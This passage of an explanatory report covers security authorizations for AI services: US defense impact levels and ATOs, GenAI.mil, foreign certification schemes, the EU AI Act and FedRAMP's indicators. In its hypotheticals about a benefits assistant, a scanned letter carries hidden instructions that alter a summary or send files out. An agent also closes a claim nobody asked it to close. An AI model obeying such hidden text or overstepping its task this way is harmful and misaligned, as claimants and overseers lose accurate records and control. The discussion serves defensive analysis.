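A 20x certification doesn't match this process well. The guide refers to the Moderate and High baselines and has the sponsor check the assessor's report against NIST's individual controls. A 20x package uses Key Security Indicators, so it may lack some of that detail. Before hiring the assessor, a vendor with only a 20x certification should ask DISA what else it will have to supply.

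DISA also considers several requirements beyond the list of controls. Users must be able to sign in with the department's identity cards. The vendor must disclose where its data centers are and who monitors them. The service must also keep working if the department disconnects from the internet during a conflict or a cyberattack. An AI assistant could fail this last requirement without its designers noticing, for example if it sends each prompt to a filter on the vendor's commercial network.

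DISA's assessors validate the report and write an overall judgment of the risk. DISA's authorizing official then decides whether to issue the provisional authorization, which covers one service, not the company or its other products. A vendor that runs its application on another provider's authorized cloud inherits many controls but still needs an authorization for the application. If the underlying cloud loses its authorization, the application may lose its own.

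The vendor must also agree to use the department's data only as the contract specifies. It has to notify the department six months before a possible change of ownership, so that customers have time to retrieve their data. That could constrain an AI startup negotiating a quick sale.

Procurement rules normally require the provisional authorization before the department awards a contract for a commercial cloud service. The department's chief information officer can waive this requirement, and a private service in a government building can get its authorization after the award but before it goes into use.

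At IL6, a vendor usually has to win a classified contract before it gets the authorization, rather than after. The authorization requires a cleared facility, and a vendor that doesn't already have one from earlier work needs a classified contract to get one cleared. Everyone who administers the service must be a cleared US citizen, and at least five of them must have passed the most thorough kind of background investigation. Schellman notes that the department may run its own penetration tests on the hosting environment in addition to the assessor's.

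### The mission owner's ATO

"Mission owner" is the guide's term for the organization that uses the service, which in the example is the medical board. The board's own authorizing official must still sign an ATO. The provisional authorization is only a partial acceptance of risk, and the official has to read the evidence behind it.

The vendor and the medical board divide the controls much as they would on the civilian side. The *Cloud Security Playbook Overview* (2024), from the Defense Department's chief information officer, adds that mission owners must themselves turn on safeguards such as encryption and logging. If the board's official finds a remaining risk unacceptable, the board can ask the vendor for a further safeguard, which then goes into the contract.

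An ATO signed by one component's official is valid only in that component, so the Army could not simply adopt the Navy's. The chief information officer and DISA can designate a service meant for everyone as an "enterprise service" and issue a single ATO that every component may reuse. An official should still check that the enterprise ATO covers the intended use. An ATO for a general chat tool may not cover a medical board's use of the tool to process entire health records, and according to the guide, some kinds of controlled information need a further assessment, such as a privacy assessment.

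### The department's guide for AI systems

None of these requirements is specific to AI. In July 2025, the Defense Department published its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) to fill that gap for the people who build AI systems and the officials who authorize them. Each component may adjust this guidance. It creates no new approval and does not exempt AI systems from the existing ones.

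The guide covers a system's life from design and development through deployment and monitoring to retirement. For the phases up to monitoring, its appendix matches types of attack to mitigations and security controls. The appendix draws heavily on ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI kept by the nonprofit MITRE. Matching them by phase helps because different people can stop an attack at different stages. If someone tampers with the training data, the model's developer has the best chance of catching it. If a patient's scanned letter contains hidden instructions to the assistant, the medical board and its vendor have to deal with it while the assistant is in use.

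The guide treats an AI system as a model on an infrastructure layer, and suggests that the model can inherit controls from that layer. The model also inherits the layer's weaknesses, so the guide recommends that the model's developers see which vulnerabilities assessors have found there. A vendor that buys its hosting should ask for these findings, because it can hardly compensate for a flaw it doesn't know about.

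Owners usually rate a system by the information it handles, but the department suggests that they also examine its outputs, at least at every reauthorization, and consider whether those call for a higher rating. For example, a planning assistant might read a hundred unclassified shipping notices and correctly infer where a unit is going. That inference could be sensitive even though no single notice is, so an owner who looked only at the inputs would rate the system too low.

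The guide says it "does not establish AI system performance expectations". It refers readers to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit and to the components' own use cases for those expectations. It does mention biased outputs and bad decisions by models, but as possible results of poor data security. An authorizing official may take test results into account, but the defense programs that test model behavior are separate from this procedure.

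### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

In 2025 the department also announced a plan to speed up authorizations and keep them current. DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart, divides the work into five phases and assigns NIST's seven steps to them:

| Phase | NIST steps |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select |
| Build | Implement |
| Test | Assess |
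| Onboard | Authorize |
| Operations | Monitor |

The steps are the same as before, and someone still has to authorize the system. The main changes are to the work before and after that decision. Security staff join the project at the design stage, along with the mission owner and the engineers. During development, the system begins sending security data to the tools that will monitor it in use. Before it goes live, reviewers validate a set of "critical controls". Afterwards, dashboards and automated alerts support a continuing authorization, and a watch officer can disconnect the system if its risk becomes too high.

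This design suits an AI service that changes every few weeks better than a large annual review does, but it catches only the problems it measures. Automated alerts can show that a server has missed a patch or that an account has too many privileges, but not that a model update has made the medical summaries worse, unless the board creates a test for that and connects it to the dashboard. The chart also doesn't list the critical controls, so a vendor cannot tell from it which ones to implement first.

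### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, is the largest use of an impact-level authorization for frontier AI. It opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) said would serve 3 million civilian and military personnel. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that every tool on the platform was certified for controlled unclassified information and IL5.

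Google Cloud likewise calls the AI "IL5-authorized" in the subheading of its announcement, but the text below ties the FedRAMP High and IL5 authorizations to the Google cloud that Gemini for Government uses. Because DISA requires a separate authorization for an application, an official who wants to reuse the approval should check DISA's catalog for what the approval covers.

In its announcement, the CDAO also says that Gemini's use of Google Search makes outputs reliable and "dramatically" reduces hallucinations (statements that a model invents), but it gives no measurements. The IL5 certification is not evidence for this claim, although readers could easily think it is because the two appear in neighboring sentences.

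ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on August 31, 2026. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration. It began with chat, files, projects and customized assistants, and the department planned to add other features. Users can now ask three companies' models the same question, which is an easy way to notice some errors, though the models may make the same mistake.

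People adopted the platform quickly. By May 2026, 1.3 million people had used it and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to DefenseScoop. The number of users has since passed 1.7 million. No authorizing official could review that many agents individually, so in practice the department has to rely on limits that apply to all of them, such as restrictions on the data they can reach and the actions they can take.

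In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the AI startup Reflection to deploy their AI on classified networks at IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use". Anthropic, the first company with models on the department's classified systems, was not included because of a dispute over permitted uses. An official told Federal News Network that GenAI.mil would also expand to both levels.

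The department's agreements with eight companies do not themselves authorize those companies to operate on classified networks. When the department announced the deals in May, DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had that approval, and the department didn't answer its questions. Because an IL6 authorization usually requires a contract first, some companies may have signed before they were authorized. A mission owner therefore can't infer from the announcement that a particular model is available for Secret data.

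### Why approvals are slow and seldom reused

People in and around the department often complain that an ATO takes too long, but Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no baseline data on how long the whole process, or any stage of it, takes. Estimates vary widely, partly because they use different start and end points. Without a baseline, the department cannot show that the Risk Management Construct, or any other reform, has saved time.

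Carroll instead relied on documents, testimony and the experiences of officials, program managers and contractors. Such evidence can explain a delay but cannot measure it, and people with a bad experience may be more eager to describe it. Her most useful finding concerns the period before formal assessment begins, which she considers the biggest loss of time for companies new to military work. Reformers have almost ignored it. A vendor may not know which official has authority over its type of system, whether that official has time to review it, or which controls the official cares about most.

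Reuse often fails because a program manager wrongly assumes that a provisional authorization, or another program's ATO, covers the new mission. Assessors also need to understand the software, the current threats, the mission and the rules to judge someone else's evidence, and Carroll finds that few people understand all four. Many assessors therefore work through the checklist, a practice she calls "compliance theater".

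The argument for faster authorization rests partly on security, because approval delays can hold up repairs as well as new products. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who came to believe that software had caused civilian deaths while fixes for known problems waited for an ATO. She also points to Ukraine, which adapted under Russian cyberattacks by rapidly adopting commercial technology. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the same Georgetown center, told DefenseScoop that the classified agreements were "long overdue", but added that users need training to avoid trusting machines too much.

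The case for caution is that some failures cannot be undone. An attacker who gets into a military system can steal plans, alter data or disable equipment when it is most needed. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, once proposed skipping all compliance work before authorization. Carroll rejects this because fining a contractor does not recover secrets that its unassessed system has leaked.

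Carroll proposes a compromise. The department would publish its critical controls and say which officials can approve what. A system that met those controls would get a presumption of adequacy, so one official's ATO would allow its use across the department, except on a list of systems such as nuclear command and control. AI "red teams" would continuously attack each system to find weaknesses. Carroll acknowledges that this has dangers, including a store of vulnerability data that would be very valuable to a spy, and too much trust in the AI's findings.

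Publishing the controls and the officials' responsibilities seems worth doing at once, since it takes little effort and addresses the stage where new vendors lose the most time. Automatic reuse is harder to justify for general-purpose AI. The security evidence for a chat assistant is much the same whether the assistant drafts supply orders or summarizes medical files, and a second office gains little by checking the firewall again. But an error that is only annoying in a supply order could end someone's career in a medical summary. A sensible version of Carroll's proposal would let the second office reuse the security evidence automatically but require it to decide, in writing, whether the assistant is good enough for its own work.

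## Comparable clearances in other countries

A vendor with every US clearance still needs separate approval to sell to a foreign government. Australia, Germany, France and Japan each have their own scheme for judging the security of cloud services. The vendor can reuse much of its evidence about encryption, logging and access in all four countries, but France's scheme can exclude an American company however good its security is.

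| | Australia: IRAP | Germany: C5 | France: SecNumCloud | Japan: ISMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses** | An assessor endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate | An independent auditor, using criteria from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which relies on evaluation reports | A registered auditor |
| **Result** | A report for the buyer to weigh | An auditor's attestation | A formal decision by the state | A place on a public list |
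| **Data location** | The buyer judges from the report | Provider must disclose it | European Union | Provider must name the countries |
| **Foreign ownership** | The buyer judges from the report | Provider must disclose which law it and its parent are subject to | Non-EU shareholders may hold at most 24% each and 39% together | No cap; provider must assess the risk from foreign law |
| **Frontier AI by late 2026** | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds (check each AI service); Salesforce's Agentforce | Amazon's cloud (check each AI service) | No US lab's own service; customers can run open-weight models on qualified clouds | Clouds that host Claude, Gemini and GPT models; ServiceNow's AI features |
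| **Tests of model behavior** | None | None, but a separate AI catalog covers it | None | None; ministries judge each use separately |

### What the vendor gets at the end

Australia's scheme is the least like a certification. Salesforce's *IRAP Report* explains that assessors examine a service independently, suggest mitigations and highlight the remaining risks. They do not pass or fail the service, which buyers often misunderstand, according to Salesforce's *IRAP PROTECTED-level collaboration platforms*. A vendor's claim to have been "assessed at PROTECTED", an Australian security classification below Secret, means only that an assessor compared the service with the controls for that level. The Australian benefits agency has to read which controls the service failed to meet and decide whether it can accept those gaps.

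The United Kingdom leaves even more of the assessment to the buyer. Its National Cyber Security Centre publishes cloud security principles for buyers to apply but does not certify services against them.

Germany's C5 is also formally voluntary, but buyers and other laws make it close to compulsory. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that government agencies and banks often treat it as decisive, and that the cost of an audit favors established companies. The current edition, C5:2026, has 168 criteria in 17 domains, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*.

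A vendor planning a German audit for 2027 should settle with its auditor which edition applies. Digital Policy Alert reports that the new edition covers audits that begin on or after June 1, 2027, while the accounting firm KPMG refers to assessment periods from that date. An audit that starts in July and covers the previous six months could therefore fall under either edition. The vendor can avoid the problem by adopting the new criteria early, which KPMG says is allowed.

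In Japan and France, a buyer can find out more quickly whether a service has been approved. Japan publishes its list on a government portal, and the Digital Agency's *Updated ISMAP cloud service list, etc* (2026) announced an update on August 31. In France, ANSSI issues a decision that names the provider, the service and the version of the rules. Its decision on S3NS, a cloud company owned by the French defense group Thales, covers infrastructure, platform and container services, but not applications that other vendors run on S3NS.

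### Whether the clearance reaches the model

The big labs have put less effort into these schemes than into FedRAMP. As of July 28, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards for the company's eight enterprise products, but none of the four government schemes. A foreign agency that wants a GPT model will therefore usually have to get it through a cloud company and check that the assessment covers the AI service as well as the underlying cloud.

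AWS had 167 services assessed at PROTECTED as of June 2026, so an Australian agency should look for Bedrock by name in the list of services. Microsoft's *2026 Independent IRAP Assessments of Microsoft's Azure, Dynamics365 and Microsoft 365* (Anderson, 2026) names whole product families, so the agency should look for the Azure OpenAI service in the IRAP report itself. Salesforce says more specifically that an assessor examined its AI agent product, Agentforce, against the PROTECTED controls. For Germany, AWS's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue* offers customers the company's C5 attestation, and they should likewise check that it names the AI service they plan to use.

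Japanese buyers have had to decide how to treat services that are only partly on the list. A company interested in supplying an AI information desk to Nara City asked whether registration of the underlying cloud was enough. Nara City's *AI総合案内に係る情報提供依頼書の質問に対する回答* states that the language model service itself must be registered, or the bidder must show equivalent security, for example through an international cloud security certificate. This seems right, because the model service receives the text of every question.

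The national scheme is less clear about a registered application that sends text to another company's model. The Japanese AI vendor TIMEWELL complains that there is no clear public guideline and that each provider decides its own position. The question will come up more often as ordinary business software gains AI features. For example, ServiceNow registered its AI features in 2026, according to Washinmura's *Now Assist and Other AI Capabilities Registered in ISMAP Cloud Service List* (2026). A ministry that buys such a product should ask which company's model processes its data and where.

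Japan's central government has a simpler arrangement for its shared Government Cloud. Digital Agency slides from the JAIPA Cloud Conference (2025) show ministries accessing Claude through Amazon, Gemini through Google and GPT-4o through Microsoft, with all processing inside Japan. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available in October 2025, some weeks before AWS opened it to US government customers in GovCloud.

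### When good security is not enough

Some governments ask who owns and runs a service as well as how secure it is, because a US court can order a US company to hand over a customer's data even if the company meets every technical control. Under the US CLOUD Act, this can include data stored abroad. Encryption helps only if the company cannot read the data, but a language model normally has to process text in readable form.

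Japan's ISMAP scheme mainly requires disclosure. In *ISMAP Never Says "Keep the Data in Japan"*, Hamamoto (2026) found no rule in the 45-page control standard that data must stay in the country. Providers must tell customers which countries may hold their data and assess the risk that foreign law could reach it. Domestic processing is therefore an extra condition of the Government Cloud, and buyers can't assume that a registered service meets it. C5 similarly requires providers to disclose where customer data is, which law governs the provider and its parent company, and how they respond to official requests for data.

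In France, by contrast, version 3.2 of the SecNumCloud rules requires cloud providers to store and process customer data in the European Union and limits how much of a provider non-European companies may own. According to OVHcloud (2026), a 2024 law and a decree of April 14, 2026 require certified cloud services for sensitive data belonging to the French state and its operators. If the French benefits agency's files fall under that law, the agency cannot use ChatGPT or Claude from their American developers' own clouds, however secure those clouds are.

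An American company can instead license its technology to a French one. S3NS runs Google's cloud software this way and obtained its SecNumCloud qualification on December 17, 2025. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS has access to Google's source code and controls operations and data storage. According to S3NS's announcement, carried by StorageNewsletter, only its employees run the service, in French data centers, and they quarantine and check each Google update before installing it. Bleu, a similar venture based on Microsoft's technology, expected to qualify by the end of 2026, according to its partner Thinkproject.

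Customers of these clouds wait longer for new technology and have fewer models to choose from. Futurum's *S3NS & Sovereignty* reports that S3NS offered services about six months after Google delivered them, and that it expects to cut the delay to about one month. Customers could already rent processors and install models themselves. A fuller AI platform with a catalog of open models was due in the second half of 2026, and Thales said it would start arriving in the third quarter. The components Futurum lists do not include Gemini, Google's closed model. The French agency's most realistic choice for sensitive files is therefore an open-weight model on a qualified cloud, even if a closed model would write better summaries.

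S3NS also still depends on its American supplier, Google, for updates, although Google cannot log in and read the files. If the updates stopped, S3NS could keep running the version it had, which would gradually become outdated and less secure.

Germany has chosen a middle course. On April 27, 2026, BSI published a separate set of sovereignty criteria called C3A, which Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)* describes as non-binding. Heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports that the cloud trade association CISPE argues the criteria contain a large loophole. The main provider must be under European control, but a subcontractor only needs to have its registered main branch in Germany or the EU, so it can belong to an American company. This matters especially for AI because the subcontractor may run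 the model and therefore receive every file. A German agency worried about US law should apply its ownership conditions to the subcontractor too.

### What the schemes ask about model behavior

None of the four schemes checks whether the assistant's summaries are accurate. Another German catalog, AIC4, comes closest. BSI wrote it for cloud services that use machine learning. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* lists robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias among its subjects, and covers development, testing and operation. A vendor with a C5 attestation may not have one for AIC4, so the German agency would have to ask for it. The agency should also ask what the vendor measured, since a good result on general questions is weak evidence of how accurately the assistant summarizes German medical records.

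In March 2026, Australia added explicit controls for AI governance and data protection to its Information Security Manual, the source of the IRAP controls. Meeting these controls can show that a vendor manages its AI responsibly, but it doesn't show how often the AI is wrong.

Japan handles AI risks outside ISMAP. Under a government guideline revised on June 12 (Digital Agency, 2026), each ministry's chief AI officer judges the risk level of a proposed use and can consult an AI help desk and an advisory board. According to the Government Cloud slides, checking the model's answers is likewise left to the application.

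### What the EU AI Act adds

French and German agencies must also follow the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their use. The act calls an organization that uses a system a "deployer" and the company that supplies it a "provider". Among legal systems, the strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. These rules address model behavior. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, lists bias, unpredictable behavior and poor accuracy among the risks they cover, but it also postponed the rules.

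| Date | What applies to a public body or its supplier |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain manipulative or unfair uses; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff, relaxed in July 2026 |
| August 2, 2026 | Duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI-generated sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on content from generators that were on the market before August 2 |
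| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including benefits decisions |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of early December 2026, a public body has fairly light duties. It must avoid the prohibited uses and take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but the amended act does not require it to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the transparency rules bind both providers and deployers of certain AI systems. If the agency let claimants ask the assistant questions, the assistant would have to tell them they were dealing with AI.

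The EU's AI Act is already stricter for companies that make general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

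The high-risk rules will require much more of the agency itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the agency must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, keep logs for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses AI to help decide their cases. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think that even correct use may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Public authorities must also register their use, and may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

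Before first using an AI system, a public body must assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the body to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must then notify the national authority. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, claimants will also gain a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly harms them. This right is formally separate from the postponed rules, but Commission slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) note that it has no practical effect until the law classifies some systems as high-risk.

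It's debatable whether an assistant that only summarizes files will count as high-risk. A provider may exempt a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions. The provider must document its reasons, and authorities can demand to see them and overrule an exemption that the provider used to get around the rules. A provider could argue that its assistant only prepares material for a caseworker. But if the summary leaves out a medical report, the caseworker may deny a claim because of the omission. The agency should ask for the provider's written reasoning before relying on an exemption.

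An agency that starts using the assistant before December 2, 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply, but only if the design does not change significantly after the 2027 date. The extra time is more useful for conventional software that stays the same for years than for a service whose vendor replaces the model every few months. Each replacement after the 2027 date could count as a significant change, and the high-risk rules would then apply to the assistant without waiting for 2030.

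## What a clearance does and does not guarantee

An authorizing official who reads the certification package for an AI service has to know which failures the evidence covers and how much to trust it on those. FedRAMP is a good clearance to examine on both points because it publishes its required security outcomes, and journalists have documented one of its most troubled reviews in detail.

### The Key Security Indicators, family by family

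FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 outcomes in ten families. Five of them also appear in an optional version, presumably for the lower classes. AWS described 12 families in a guide to the earlier pilot, so a vendor that prepared from an old guide should check the current list.

None of the 46 items mentions AI, accuracy or bias. An AI specialist skimming the list could easily think otherwise, because some of its terms are also used in AI. Here, "training" means security courses for the vendor's staff, "drift" means settings that have strayed from the approved ones, and "model" appears only in the phrase "authorization model".

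An indicator can still be indirectly relevant to a language model's behavior if it limits what the model can access, records what the model did, or helps the vendor test and identify the version in use. On a fairly generous reading, 15 of the 46 indicators do one of these things.

| Family | Indicators | What meeting them would show about a language model | Indirect bearing on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
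| Cybersecurity education | 1 | Nothing | None |
| Change management | 4 | The vendor logs and tests changes, which may include a new model | All 4 |
| Cloud native architecture | 8 | Which services and networks the model can reach | 3: defined privileges, traffic limits, logical networking |
| Identity and access management | 6 | What an agent's account may open, and whether the vendor can shut it off | 4: automated account management, least privilege, just-in-time access, response to suspicious activity |
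| Incident response | 3 | Nothing, unless the vendor treats a bad answer as an incident | None |
| Monitoring, logging and auditing | 5 | A record exists of the events the vendor chose to log | 3: list of logged events, central log, log review |
| Policy and inventory | 5 | At most, that the vendor's inventory includes the model | None |
| Recovery planning | 4 | The service can come back after a breakdown | None |
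| Supply chain risk | 2 | The vendor watches for flaws in outside software, and perhaps in a model it bought | None |
| Service configuration | 8 | The model file is the one the vendor meant to run | 1: integrity checks |

The count involves some judgment. For example, one could add automated drift detection, because it would catch an unauthorized edit to the vendor's standing instructions to the assistant. But no indicator, on any reading, requires anyone to look at the assistant's answers.

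The most relevant indicator requires the vendor to automate the testing of changes throughout deployment, which presumably includes testing new versions of the model. The vendor could meet this requirement by checking that a new version starts, responds within two seconds and refuses requests from people who haven't signed in. It could also meet it by running the new version on a thousand medical files and comparing the summaries with ones that doctors have checked. Only the second kind of test would help the benefits agency judge the model's summaries. The official should be able to find out from the security decision record which kind the vendor chose.

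Logging and access limits help less than they appear to. The vendor chooses which events to log, so it could record that a caseworker sent a file at 10:14 without keeping the text of the answer. There are good privacy reasons not to keep that text. The access indicators apply to the vendor's side of the service. The agency controls which case files the assistant can open through a setting in its own system, which the certification doesn't cover.

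### Five failures of the benefits assistant

Suppose the vendor meets all 46 indicators. The table shows what would happen in five cases.

| Failure | Result |
|---|---|
| A thief goes after case files on the vendor's servers | Mostly prevented |
| A summary leaves out a crucial medical report | Missed |
| The assistant gives advice that is biased against one group | Missed |
| Hidden text in a letter changes the summary | Missed, though the indicators may stop a leak |
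| An agent does more than its task | Prevented if its account lacks permission, otherwise only recorded |

The indicators are designed to guard against theft. If a thief tricks one of the vendor's engineers into entering a password on a fake website, phishing-resistant sign-in should make the password useless. If the thief gets in anyway, the engineer's account should give access only to what the job requires, and only for as long as needed. The vendor should have encrypted the data, and a tamper-resistant log should record what the thief opened. Any of these safeguards can fail, but the thief would have to get past several.

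In the second case, the assistant summarizes a 300-page file and leaves out the only specialist report that supports the claim. The caseworker had permission to open the file, the connection was secure, and the log shows a successful request. Nobody would have a reason to look for the omission until an appeal, when the claimant's lawyer might discover it if someone had kept the summary.

Biased advice is harder to find, because no single answer has to be wrong. Suppose caseworkers ask the assistant which files need a closer look, and it flags claimants with foreign names more often than others with the same medical history. A caseworker who sees 20 files a week will probably never notice. To find the pattern, someone has to submit the same file many times with only the name changed, or compare thousands of real answers across groups. None of the indicators requires the vendor to do either.

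The fourth case is the scanned letter with a hidden instruction to describe the disability as severe. At the network level, it looks like an ordinary file from an authorized user. FedRAMP links three indicators to NIST's control on validating input, though it added the link for the network traffic indicator only in October 2026. That control is meant partly to keep software from treating data as commands, which is the problem here, but the usual method is to check that the input has the expected form, and a letter with an extra sentence still does. The indicators are more useful if the hidden text tells the assistant to send the file to an outside address, because limits on outbound traffic may block the transfer. The same certified service could therefore stop the leak and still deliver the false summary.

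For the last case, suppose the agency has turned the assistant into an agent that can request missing records from doctors. A caseworker asks it to get a file ready, and it notices that the claimant missed a deadline and tries to close the claim. If its account can request records but not close claims, the attempt fails. If the agency saved time by giving it a caseworker's full permissions, the claim closes and the log records an authorized action. Access limits cannot distinguish a closure the caseworker wanted from one she didn't. The agency should at least give the agent its own account, so that the log shows which actions were the agent's.

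An assessor who noticed these gaps could not add a test on their own. FedRAMP tells assessors there are "no more ghost rules", meaning that they must not enforce anything that isn't a written requirement on its website. An agency has more freedom, because the May draft of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) restricts only additional *security* requirements on certified services. Tests for accuracy and bias seem to fall outside that restriction. A test for hidden instructions could well count as security, so an agency may need the formal finding of a demonstrable need before it can require the vendor to run one.

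### What NIST's AI overlays would add

NIST's planned overlays are the most likely way for AI-specific safeguards to enter the federal security process. They would adapt the control catalog to AI, so each agency would not have to work out for itself what, for example, least privilege means for an AI agent. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposes five overlays: one for assistants based on language models, one for predictive AI, two for agents (working alone or in groups), and one for developers.

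Progress has been slow. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and asked for comments on an outline of the predictive overlay by February 13, 2026. NIST (2026) presents the outline as a preview of two reports, one on the general method and one on predictive AI, such as a model the benefits agency might use to score claims for fraud risk. Eight months after the comment deadline, NIST had published no full draft.

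The finished overlays would probably help with two of the five failures. They will draw on NIST's catalog of attacks on machine learning, so the overlay for assistants should cover hidden instructions, and those for agents will almost certainly cover permissions. They are unlikely to do much about false summaries or biased advice, because NIST has focused them on information security.

A finished overlay would not by itself change what a FedRAMP certification covers. An agency could apply it to its own part of the system, but vendors would have to follow it only if FedRAMP added it to their rules. FedRAMP can revise those rules quickly. On October 13, it changed the links to NIST controls for 40 of the 46 indicators.

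### The case for leaving behavior out

There is a good argument that security certifiers should not judge a model's behavior at all, because how accurate an assistant has to be depends on its use. Most offices would be satisfied with an assistant that leaves something out of 2 percent of meeting minutes. But if it leaves a medical report out of its summaries of 2 percent of disability files, an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year has 2,000 defective summaries. FedRAMP certifies the service before knowing how an agency will use it, and usually for many agencies at once.

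The assessors also have the wrong expertise for grading behavior. They are accredited as cybersecurity inspection bodies, and knowing how to find a misconfigured firewall doesn't prepare them to spot a missing diagnosis. A government-wide grade for behavior might even do harm, because agencies could misread it as an acceptance of risk for the whole government, as they did for years with FedRAMP authorizations. The Defense Department divides the work similarly. Its AI security guide leaves performance to a separate toolkit and to each component.

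This argument is convincing for accuracy and bias, but less so for manipulation. A model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document depends somewhat on the system around it, but much less than its accuracy does. If 30 agencies each test the same model for this tendency, they duplicate the kind of work that FedRAMP was created to consolidate. FedRAMP could require vendors to run a standard test on each version of the model and publish the results, without setting a pass mark. Agencies would then start from the same results and test only what is specific to their own use.

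This division of work also depends on agencies doing their share. Many can't do it well even for security, where the vendor gives them the evidence.

### The GCC High review

Despite its reviewers' doubts, FedRAMP authorized GCC High, Microsoft's version of Office 365 for agencies and contractors with sensitive data. In an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, Dudley and Burke found that two teams of reviewers had failed to get a clear view of the product's security in nearly five years.

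The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, after an outside assessor and its own staff had examined it. FedRAMP's reviewers started that April. They asked for diagrams showing how data travels between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Team members said Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams, but Microsoft called the request too challenging. The reviewers then asked for diagrams of the email service alone. After some months, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the encryption happens. By October 2023, the reviewers had spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions without getting past the email service. FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft to start over if it still wanted approval.

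A new director restarted the work in the summer of 2024. This time the reviewers looked at other evidence instead of the diagrams. They got through two of the product's many services, email and Teams, and found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In their summary, they reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product anyway, on December 26, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

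The reviewers also explained in their summary that the reason was the effect a refusal would have on agencies already using the product. By the time they reached a conclusion, they could no longer realistically refuse. The Justice Department had relied on the product for more than four years, and its chief information officer had sided with Microsoft in a meeting with FedRAMP. Defense contractors had also bought it.

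The same thing could happen with AI. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the discounts that AI companies have offered agencies since 2025 with the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft gave the government after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s. A tool that costs an agency almost nothing spreads quickly, and an official who finds a serious problem a year later will have to take the tool away from thousands of colleagues.

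### How Microsoft and the government replied

Microsoft disputes much of this account. John Bergin, who dealt with FedRAMP for the company, told ProPublica that no standard existed for the diagrams, so reviewers could always find something missing. A spokesperson said Microsoft had found other ways to share the information, had never received the critical findings from the 2024 review, and had since met the conditions of the authorization. Lorimer (2026) published Microsoft's public response, *Built on Trust*, the same day as the article. He called the article "flawed reporting" and described the review as comprehensive and exhaustive. He added that plans to fix remaining problems are a normal part of an authorization, and that agencies' chief information officers can get the complete package through FedRAMP.

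Bergin's complaint has some merit, because a reviewer who can't say exactly what would be sufficient is hard to satisfy. But it doesn't explain why other large providers supplied the diagrams. Lorimer's post doesn't mention them, or say how many of the product's services the reviewers examined. Bergin called the reviewers' findings "pretty damning" when Dudley and Burke read them to him.

Many of ProPublica's sources are anonymous, but the article also relies on internal documents, meeting minutes and former officials who spoke on the record. It shows that the reviewers couldn't tell whether Microsoft had left data unencrypted or whether anyone had broken in through one of the unexamined services. It does not show that either happened. At least one of the unknowns turned out to matter. In 2025, Justice officials learned from an earlier ProPublica investigation that Microsoft was using engineers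 in China to service the department's cloud systems, although the department bars non-citizens from helping to maintain its technology without a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using engineers in China for this work.

FedRAMP's parent agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), told the reporters that the program exists to give agencies enough information to judge the risks themselves, not to rule on whether a service is "secure enough". By that standard, FedRAMP did its job, because the cover report disclosed the gaps. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the 2024 White House memo on the program, thinks the public expects more when it hands over its data. The memo called for rigorous reviews that validate providers' encryption.

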